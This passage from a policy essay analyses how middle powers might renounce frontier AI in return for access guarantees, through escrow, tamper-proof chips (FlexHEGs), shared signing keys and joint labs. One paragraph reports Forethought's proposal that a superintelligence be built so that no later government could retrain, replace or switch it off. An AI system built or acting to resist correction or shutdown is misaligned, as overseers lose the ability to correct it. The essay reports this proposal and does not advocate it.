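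A geographical limit would be simpler, because a missile that disabled itself over Canadian territory would only have to determine where it was, not who had started a war. The locks that prevent people from firing nuclear weapons without authorisation are a loose precedent, though they restrain individual officers and not the government that owns the weapons.

*Automatic degradation* would punish an attack by disabling something the attacker needs. Patell and Guest's example is a switch that cuts the power to crucial military data centres when sensors detect a first strike. As with snapback, the penalty follows unless someone stops it. Without an override, a false alarm could be disastrous, but a state with overwhelming power might abuse an override to escape the penalty. Such a state could also build new systems without the switch.

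### Guarantees built into the chip

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more general device called a *FlexHEG*. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a small "guarantee processor" that checks everything going in and out. The processor could produce a signed record showing, for instance, that a training run had stayed below an agreed limit, without revealing how the model worked. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and could also burn out tiny fuses to disable the chip permanently.

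The processor could enforce rules as well as report on them. Its firmware, the software built into it, would expire after perhaps three months, and the processor would stop until the owner installed a version with the required digital signatures. The designers use expiry because an owner could block an order to stop but could not forge a signature. Separate licences could control particular activities in the same way. A large training run, for example, might need signatures from several governments to begin.

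A renouncing state with a signature of this kind could withhold approval for the promisor's next frontier model until the promisor delivered the current one. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, expect such vetoes to serve mainly as bargaining power for states that are behind. But they assume that most of the approving parties would be major powers, and suggest that smaller states might share one signature, in which case Canada might be unable to withhold approval on its own.

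The rules for renewing firmware determine who can disable whose chips. Suppose the United States, China and a bloc of smaller states each hold a signing key, and new rules need all three signatures. If extending the old firmware also takes three, any one party can stop everyone's chips by refusing to sign. That would be especially dangerous if it had secretly found a way to bypass the restrictions on its own chips. If two signatures are enough, two parties can threaten the third. If one is enough, no party can shut down the others' chips, but a government could approve stricter rules in public and secretly keep the old firmware running in its own data centres.

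Aarne and Petrie suggest a minimum set of permitted uses to limit this danger. Small clusters, and models the authorities had already approved as safe, would keep working after the firmware expired. This could keep a renouncing state's hospitals running during a dispute. They warn that these permitted uses would be very hard to build into early versions, because nobody could reliably correct a mistake in rules that never expire.

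The device would also bind a promisor less tightly than a renouncing state, because a country that makes chips can gradually leave the system by making unprotected ones, which a country that imports them cannot do. No country currently has a complete domestic supply chain for frontier chips, so even a chipmaking country would need time and help from others to leave.

Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to ask whether two leading powers would stay in an agreement of this kind. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each. Winning an uncontrolled race is worth V, the race has a probability d of ending in catastrophe, and the first to break the agreement has a probability w of winning if there is no catastrophe. Losing is worth nothing, so breaking the agreement is worth

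V(1 − d)w

They think an agreement could last if winning were worth about 1.5, the risk of catastrophe were 10 per cent and the defector's chance of winning were 75 per cent. With those figures, defection is worth 1.01 and keeping the agreement is worth 1, so a party would be almost indifferent between them. A renouncing state has no frontier programme with which to race. If the promisor's chance of winning is therefore close to 100 per cent, defection is worth 1.35 to it, even before allowing for the lower risk of catastrophe without a rival. The promisor then needs some further penalty or physical restraint to keep its word.

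Everyone would also have to trust the chips. Aarne and Petrie propose an open design, joint supervision of factories and detailed examination of perhaps one finished device in a thousand. They calculate that if someone tampered with 1,000 devices, the sample would have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one of them. A single compromised device would almost certainly escape examination, and one may be enough to extract a powerful model.

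In April 2025 the complete FlexHEG was still only a design. Some components existed, including chips that encrypt the data they are processing, but Petrie and colleagues expected strong physical protection and sophisticated verification to take several years. Patell and Guest repeated that estimate in February 2026.

### Holding the model locally

The most direct way to protect access would be to keep a copy of the model on the renouncing state's soil. With the unencrypted weights and enough chips, the state could run the model for as long as its hardware lasted. An order like the one of June 2026 could stop the next model from arriving, but it could not switch off a copy already in use. Open-weight models already provide this protection, though they are not usually at the frontier.

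Promisors are unlikely to hand over their best models in this form. The recipient could pass them on or lose them to thieves, and Patell and Guest note that anyone with the weights can cheaply undo much of the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests.

Petrie and colleagues propose a compromise they call *controlled deployment*. The promisor encrypts the weights so that only approved FlexHEG chips in the recipient's data centre can run them. The recipient can use the model privately but cannot copy it, alter it or remove its safeguards. Petrie and colleagues describe this access as irrevocable.

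Giving the state a model would be irrevocable only if the promisor could not stop the chips that run it. If the chips' firmware expires every three months and needs the promisor's signature to be renewed, the state holds the model but the promisor still controls whether it runs. A permanent exemption for that model would solve this, but the promisor could not withdraw the model if it later discovered that it was more dangerous than expected. The two sides have to decide in advance which risk they prefer. As a middle course, any one of several governments could be allowed to renew permission for ordinary use, so that the promisor could not end it alone.

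Even permanent access to one model does not guarantee access to the next. Aarne and Petrie consider a rule under which the promisor's chips would not run a new model until other states had received it. A renouncing state would want this, because the promisor's own use of new models would depend on keeping its promise to supply them. They think the rule would be hard to enforce without a trusted third party, and that states would more likely rely on diplomatic pressure to make one another share.

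### Building the model together

A promisor might also cheat by supplying a poor model while keeping a better one secret. To address this problem, Goldstein and Salib propose a joint laboratory for the United States and China. It would combine leading teams, such as those of OpenAI and DeepSeek, and both governments would direct their AI investment to it. As long as it was the best laboratory in the world, each country would know that its rival had nothing better.

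The laboratory would train one base model and adapt it separately for each country. Each of the two governments would also get roughly half of the chips used to run models. Goldstein and Salib explain that the best model is of little use to a country that can run only one ten-thousandth as many copies as its rival.

Japan or Canada might send researchers to a US-led laboratory, though neither could realistically demand half of America's computing power. These researchers would see new models during training, which would make it harder for the promisor to pass off an older one as its best. They would also keep skills their country would need to restart its own programme. But the laboratory would have to own enough computing power outside the promisor's territory, or the promisor could exclude the foreign staff and keep the models. Such an exclusion is not a remote possibility, since the order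 of June 2026 covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States.

The arrangement would also fail if a private American company overtook the joint laboratory. Member states would need a way to check for secret frontier training elsewhere, and Aarne and Petrie suggest that FlexHEGs could help. Goldstein and Salib treat the spread of ideas between the two countries as a benefit because both are supposed to advance together, but a great power making the promise would see it as a leak if it wanted to keep its lead.

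| Arrangement | Security or access? | Who can switch it off? | If the promisor stops updates or deposits | What must others verify? | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fuel bank | Access | The IAEA can refuse a release; transit states could delay it | The uranium keeps its value | The recipient's compliance with safeguards | Yes |
| AI reserve | Access | The body that runs it | The last model remains but falls behind | That deposits match the promisor's current models | No |
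| Compute escrow | Either | The host can seize or destroy the chips | The deposit loses value | The breach, and the number and quality of chips | No, though companies already use chips abroad |
| Active shields and automatic degradation | Security | Ideally nobody acting alone | New weapons may lack the restraints | The devices, and the absence of unrestricted weapons | No |
| FlexHEGs with shared approval | Either | Governments with signing keys | Chips may stop when the firmware expires | Design, manufacture and stocks of unprotected chips | Some components |
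| Unencrypted local weights | Access | Only the state that holds them | The model still runs but falls behind | That it is the promised model | Yes, for open-weight models |
| Encrypted local weights | Access | Whoever controls firmware and licences | The model falls behind, and may stop | The model, the chips and the renewal rules | Some components |
| Joint laboratory | Mainly access | The government where its computing power sits | National laboratories may overtake it | That nobody has a better model elsewhere | No |

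### The promisor's objections

A promisor has reason to fear losing control of its models, because copies in several countries give thieves more places to attack and a theft cannot be undone. Stronger enclosures would reduce this risk but could also weaken the escrow. Petrie and colleagues, for example, want chips to disable themselves when a foreign government tries to seize them. The promisor would still be penalized by losing its property, but the injured state would get useless hardware instead of compensation.

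Governments would also resist the loss of sovereignty. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would now accept their escrow, active shields or automatic degradation, and far from obvious that it should. The objection is strongest where foreigners would gain control over American weapons or training runs, and weaker for a modest number of chips in a friendly country, since American companies already place data centres abroad for commercial reasons.

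A promisor might also worry that binding itself once would invite more demands. Patell and Guest warn that better ways of making commitments could help adversaries coerce the United States into unreasonable ones. A state whose signature is required for training runs could likewise withhold it to win a trade dispute. The treaty could limit the veto to cases in which a tribunal had found a default, but the chips would then need a reliable way to verify the tribunal's ruling, such as by checking its digital signature.

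Some protection is possible before the more ambitious hardware is ready. Petrie and colleagues expect early systems to rely on locks, tamper-evident seals, sensors and cameras around existing chips. These might be good enough for an escrow in a country that both sides trusted, or for a reserve of models a little behind the frontier. They would probably not stop a determined government from extracting the weights, so a promisor would still have good reason to keep its most capable models at home.

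## When would accepting such a deal make sense?

Treaty clauses, escrow and sealed chips could make a promisor more likely to keep its word, but none of them would make it certain. A state considering an offer therefore has to decide how much doubt it can live with. That depends on three values. B is what the deal is worth to the state if the promisor keeps its promise, and L is what it is worth if the promisor breaks it. A is the value of the best alternative, meaning whatever the state would do if it refused. If the promisor has a chance p of keeping its word, signing is worth pB + (1 − p)L on average. That is better than refusing when

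p > (A − L)/(B − L)

The numerator is how much worse off the state would be if it signed and the promisor cheated than if it had refused. The denominator is how much better off the state would be after signing if the promise were kept than if it were broken.

### Three invented cases

| What the state gives up | B | A | L | Chance of a kept promise it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A serious programme, closed completely | 100 | 40 | −50 | 60% |
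| The same programme, but it keeps its engineers and chips | 100 | 40 | 10 | 33% |
| An option it could never have used | 100 | 0 | −10 | 9% |

A state that closes a serious programme and comes to depend on foreign AI would be far worse off after a cut-off than if it had refused the deal. For such a state, accepting makes sense only if the promisor has at least a 60 per cent chance of keeping its word, which is harder to achieve the longer the promise has to last. A promisor with a 95 per cent chance of honouring the deal in any one year has slightly less than a 60 per cent chance of honouring it for ten years. This calculation slightly understates the deal's value, since a state cheated in the tenth year has already had nine years of supply.

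If the same state keeps the means to restart, a broken promise does less damage, so the threshold falls to a one-in-three chance that the promise will be kept, even though the promisor is no more trustworthy. Without those means, the promisor would have to raise the value of a kept promise from 100 to 220 to lower the threshold that far. A state that doubts its promisor may therefore do better to bargain for the means to restart than for a larger offer. The promisor might offer less to a state that could restart, but even if B fell to 70, the state would need only a 50 per cent chance.

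A state with no realistic programme can sensibly sign even if it expects the promisor to cheat nine times out of ten. Signatures from many such states would therefore be little evidence that the promise is believable. The threshold is this low only if they give up almost nothing by signing. If the agreement also restricted their universities and ordinary data centres, L might be −40, and they would need a 29 per cent chance that the promisor keeps its word.

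The rule treats a promise as either kept or broken, but a supplier may keep its promise only in part. If the state closing its programme can realistically expect a service worth at most 60, it should set B to 60, which raises its threshold from 60 to 82 per cent.

### Consent without trust

A promisor can get a state to sign by making its promise more believable or more generous, or by lowering A, the value of refusing. The draft by Scher and colleagues would lower A with chip bans, sanctions and possibly force.

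Suppose such measures cut A from 40 to −30 for the state that would close its programme. It would then need only a 13 per cent chance that the promise would be kept to accept the deal, although it trusts the promisor no more than before and probably less. If A fell below −50, it would sign even if it knew the promise would be broken. A government that signs under such pressure will want to hide some chips and to leave the deal once the pressure eases. It should also allow for the possibility that the great powers are bluffing. If it sees an even chance of that, A averages 5 and the threshold rises to 37 per cent.

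Milder pressure can have a similar effect. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) describes a draft State Department letter about Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group. The letter, which Reuters reported in August, would tell governments that they could not combine membership with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The likely target was a new Chinese-led AI organisation, but the wording could also cover a project among American allies. Reuters could not establish whether Washington would send the letter.

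### Staying a customer

For most middle powers, the realistic alternative to such a deal is to buy frontier AI without giving up the right to develop it. In *Import Imperatives*, Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, argues for buying it through long-term framework agreements that governments negotiate with the major developers. These would cover both the state's own use and the terms on which its companies buy. He considers ordinary subscriptions too fragile because young companies set the terms and keep changing them. The nearest existing model is the Tech Prosperity Deal between Britain and the United States, which has stalled.

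Leicht separates the risks to an importer by severity, since each needs a different remedy:

- A supplier may raise prices or withhold its best version, as software vendors do. Buyers can protect themselves by building systems that work with several suppliers' models.
- A supplier may throttle service, as oil exporters do, because it wants higher prices or needs the computing power for something else. Nobody can stockpile AI, so buyers need data centres in several countries and some of their own.
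- A supplier may cut a country off altogether. Leicht thinks no importer can fully escape this risk, because a state that ran its whole economy on home-built AI would be broke before the emergency came. It can keep secure facilities for national-security work, and close allies can jointly keep a second-rank developer such as Mistral alive as a fallback.

Chatham House, the British foreign-policy institute, cites the United Arab Emirates as a state that bargained well. The UAE used its capital and energy to become the first foreign partner in OpenAI's Stargate project and gained access to advanced models. But Chatham House calls such an alignment a bet that one superpower will remain willing and able to supply AI, and it advises states to keep a way out.

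A promisor that already sells freely has little left to offer in return for renunciation. If good import terms raise A from 40 to 80, the deal makes sense for the state that would close its programme only if the promise has at least an 87 per cent chance of being kept. But imports are also uncertain, as the order of June 2026 showed, so A has to be an average over good and bad years. An importer that loses its supply and has no programme is in much the same position as a renouncing state whose promisor has cheated, except that it is still free to start one.

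### Making the supplier need its customers

Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, wants middle powers to deter the United States and its AI companies from cutting off their access. Middle powers would host data centres for American developers in return for guaranteed access, adopt AI widely so that the companies would lose more revenue by leaving, and buy large stakes in those companies. They would also support American foreign policy while building a relationship with China, so that they could credibly threaten to send their chips and chip-making equipment there. Much later, they might demand kill switches that would let them destroy American data centres if Washington withdrew access.

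American developers have their own reasons to accept some of this. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that they may want to spread their political and geopolitical risk beyond the United States, but only if a large foreign data centre takes about 18 to 24 months to build rather than four years.

Most of these measures raise the value of future cooperation to the promisor, and the kill switch adds a penalty. But they also lower L, because a country that runs its economy on American AI increases its own potential losses far more than the supplier's. The supplier can also reduce its own dependence. In an interview with Reed (2026), Leicht points out that the United States has an incentive to rebuild industries at home and cut its partners out.

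The economist Cristina Caffarra rejects the whole approach in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026). Her target is a later proposal by Leicht to combine Europe's industrial skills and data with American frontier models, which she predicts would deepen Europe's capture by American companies. Brookings accepts that dependence is mutual but warns that openly using it as a weapon would invite the confrontation that middle powers want to avoid. The kill switch is an extreme case of this danger, because a country able to destroy American data centres would become a military concern for Washington.

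As a fallback in case economic leverage fails, Forethought proposes that middle powers press the United States to build its superintelligence to refuse to help crush other countries. This would be binding only if no later government could retrain the system, replace it or switch it off. Forethought concedes that giving up such power to AI might seem insane to Americans, and adds that the longer middle powers wait, the less leverage they have to demand it.

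### Building a frontier model together

Forethought advises middle powers against building their own frontier models, but Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) take the opposite view in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*. They describe a choice between "dependency" on American or Chinese systems and the "weakness" that comes from using less AI, and propose that mid-sized economies avoid both by forming a partnership. Training a model costs the same however many countries use it, so members could share a bill that none could pay alone. Abecassis and colleagues add that 87 of the 100 most-cited researchers in machine learning come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That count is generous because it includes people from those countries who already work for American companies.

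Computing power is the harder problem. In October 2025 the G7 countries other than the United States had the equivalent of about 79,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in known clusters, compared with 1,079,000 in the United States. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, in *Access is Not Safety*, report that newer methods let data centres in different countries work on one training run, though nobody has yet shown this at the scale of the largest models. Apart from supply, another reason they give for building is that a partner in the project would have a say in how the developer trains and tests a model, which a customer does not have.

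Estimates of the cost differ widely, partly because they measure different things. Abecassis and colleagues project that in 2028 a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion and a leading cluster $20.6 billion. Neither figure covers years of continuous work. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) considers an entire rival programme, which he told Reed would cost something like $500 billion over four years and need about 3 million of Nvidia's newer Blackwell-class chips. He calls these educated guesses. He also expects every six months of delay to add roughly $100 billion, so a coalition that waited two years would pay about $900 billion.

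Rich democracies could together afford $500 billion, but their current efforts are tiny by comparison. In July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven large AI computing centres, backed by up to €10 billion of public money. Canada is putting $1.6 billion into its national developer, Cohere, according to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* In December, according to enikos.gr, eight European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, promised to work on joint AI projects, but that falls far short of a shared frontier laboratory.

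The United States could also obstruct the project. It could refuse export licences for the chips, or stop the project's engineers from using American coding agents, which Leicht considers the best available by far. It could retaliate on tariffs or intelligence sharing. It could also draw members away one at a time, for instance by offering Britain new data centres and an exemption from export controls. Leicht thinks the most likely founders are the EU, Canada and Australia. He proposes that members commit most of their money, staff and infrastructure in advance so that leaving would be difficult.

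An offer to buy off a member of the joint programme would look much like a renunciation deal. If Britain accepted one, the programme would lose a contributor, A would fall for Canada and France, and both would become more willing to accept poor terms. States that expect similar offers therefore have reason to consult one another before any of them replies.

Leicht himself thinks the programme probably won't happen, and a government should count it at its expected value, not at what it would be worth if it succeeded. Suppose a frontier programme would be worth 90 to a member if it succeeded and −20 if it failed. It would need a 55 per cent chance of success to match the 40 assumed for A. guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, replies that Leicht's essay risks becoming a case for doing nothing. Abecassis and colleagues argue that even a partnership that missed the frontier would leave its members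 with skilled staff, useful data and a stronger negotiating position. If they are right, failure would be less bad than the −20 assumed here.

### The Vassal's Wager and the restraint pact

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* argues that middle powers should try to stop the AI race altogether. It uses the term "Vassal's Wager" for allying with one superpower and hoping that it wins. For the wager to succeed, the patron must develop superintelligence first, keep control of it and avoid a devastating war. Even then, the ally would have no recourse if the patron violated its sovereignty. If, for illustration, the three conditions had independent chances of 50, 80 and 80 per cent, the patron would meet all of them only 32 per cent of the time, and that figure excludes the risk that it would break its promises.

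A deal in which the weaker state stops developing frontier AI while its patron continues is this same wager, plus a treaty. Some of the risk remains even if the state refuses: if the patron starts a war or loses control of its AI, a state that turned down the deal and kept buying imports would suffer too. The low odds are therefore a reason to refuse only when the state has an alternative that would improve them.

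The same researchers propose that middle powers form a coalition without waiting for the superpowers. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders and limit imports of outsiders' AI services. Penalties would rise to full economic isolation as a country pursued more dangerous research. In extreme cases, members could treat that research as an imminent armed attack and claim a right of self-defence. The pact would take effect once its members accounted for a fifth of the world's economic output and a fifth of its population. The population condition is demanding, since the EU, Japan, South Korea, Britain, Canada and Australia together have less than a tenth of the world's people.

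The researchers admit that timing is the main weakness. A superpower that believed it was close to superintelligence might accept even severe economic isolation for a chance of total victory. Washington could also pressure members individually, as it could with a joint programme.

Governments have so far done much less. In autumn 2026 twenty countries and the EU called for measures to control frontier models, but Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) describes this as just a call to action. Canada, France and others then signed a voluntary declaration on AI safety, but BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that the American and Chinese governments had not signed it. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a stronger proposal from Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr, under which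 middle powers would let AI companies into their combined markets only after mandatory testing and independent audits. That would be far easier to agree on than a trade war, though it would regulate the race without ending it.

### Where these authors disagree

| Proposal | Can middle powers build at the frontier? | Does dependence restrain the supplier? | Are second-best models enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
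| Import deals (Leicht) | Not alone; together only at enormous cost | A cut-off would hurt the supplier, but the present US administration may not care | Not for many important uses |
| Mutual dependence (Forethought) | Very hard | Yes, if middle powers build it up early and have China as an alternative | Not for national security |
| Joint programme (Abecassis and colleagues) | Yes, if they pool resources | No, the supplier can exploit it | For many commercial uses, but not for defence |
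| Restraint pact | Their chances are slim | Not once the supplier has superintelligence | No, because the leader's advantage keeps growing |

The disagreement about building is partly about definitions. Abecassis and colleagues would count a model "at or near the frontier" as success, while Leicht estimates the cost of a programme that could match the leaders and keep up with them. Middle powers can already make respectable models. South Korea produced eight notable models in 2025, compared with 59 from the United States and 35 from China, according to a South Korean ministry's figures cited by Brookings. But on present budgets, a government estimating A should assume at most a model somewhat behind the frontier.

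Mutual dependence can deter a government from pressuring its customers for advantage, because such a government weighs costs and benefits. It offers less protection against a hurried security decision made for domestic reasons. This distinction helps reconcile two of Leicht's claims. In *Import Imperatives* he calls a cut-off a "nuclear option" that would wreck the exporting country's credibility and its companies' business. In *The Moonshot*, written just after the June order, he says that no economic incentive truly binds the current administration. By his account, Washington issued the order without seriously considering the effect on its allies.

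Whether second-best models are good enough depends on the use. Leicht expects small advantages to decide competition across the economy, as they do in high-speed financial trading, and thinks a country needs AI as good as its attackers have. But he also told Reed that a few months' lead in research may matter little when a new product takes 24 months to reach the market. Brookings adds that cheap Chinese open-weight models weaken the commercial case for spending heavily on another general-purpose model. If slightly older models are good enough, a state loses less by refusing the deal and less by being betrayed. With A at 70 and L at 50, for example, it needs a 40 per cent chance that the promise will be kept. This holds only if the treaty lets renouncing states use open models and somebody continues to publish them.

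### If the main fear is catastrophe

The calculations so far treat frontier AI as something a state wants and may fail to get. But a government might be more afraid that somebody will build a superintelligence nobody can control. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two superpowers that each choose to race or to pause, where racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. They measure the harm from a catastrophe relative to the value of winning safely, and allow the harm to be larger.

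When the superpowers think this cost is low, both race, especially if they are nearly level. When they think it is high enough, each prefers to pause regardless of what the other does. In between, each may be willing to pause only if it trusts the other to do the same, or the leader may pause while the follower races to overtake it. A mutual pause is easier to sustain when the winner's prize is smaller or when there is some doubt about whether superintelligence is possible. The paper is a preprint that has not yet been peer-reviewed, and its analysis leaves out middle powers.

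A middle power should want restraint more than either superpower does, because it shares the risk of catastrophe and has almost no chance of winning the race. It could lose its independence even if the race ended safely.

This fear changes the acceptance rule. If catastrophe would cost the state D, and its signature lowers the chance of catastrophe by r, signing is worth an extra rD whether or not the promisor delivers the promised benefits. The condition becomes

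p > (A − L − rD)/(B − L)

Suppose D is 1,000 and signing cuts the risk by five percentage points. For the state that would close its programme, the chance that the promise will be kept then needs to be only 27 per cent, instead of 60 per cent, to justify signing. If signing cuts the risk by more than nine points, that state should sign even if it expects to receive none of the promised chips or models.

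But r is the effect of one state's signature, not of the whole agreement. If the great powers would stop anyway, a state gets the same reduction in risk without signing. Canada's signature alone might lower the risk by a tenth of a point, which would lower its threshold only from 60 to 59 per cent. The Netherlands, whose company ASML makes machines that every advanced chip factory needs, could make a much larger difference.

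The argument also requires the promisor to stop building. If only the weaker state renounces frontier AI, the race goes on and r is close to zero. If the promisor signs a general halt and then secretly resumes training, the extra safety is lost along with the deal's other benefits. A state that joins mainly out of fear can do without the promised benefits, but it needs the limits on the great powers themselves. It should therefore negotiate for inspectors in American and Chinese data centres before it asks for a better supply of chips.
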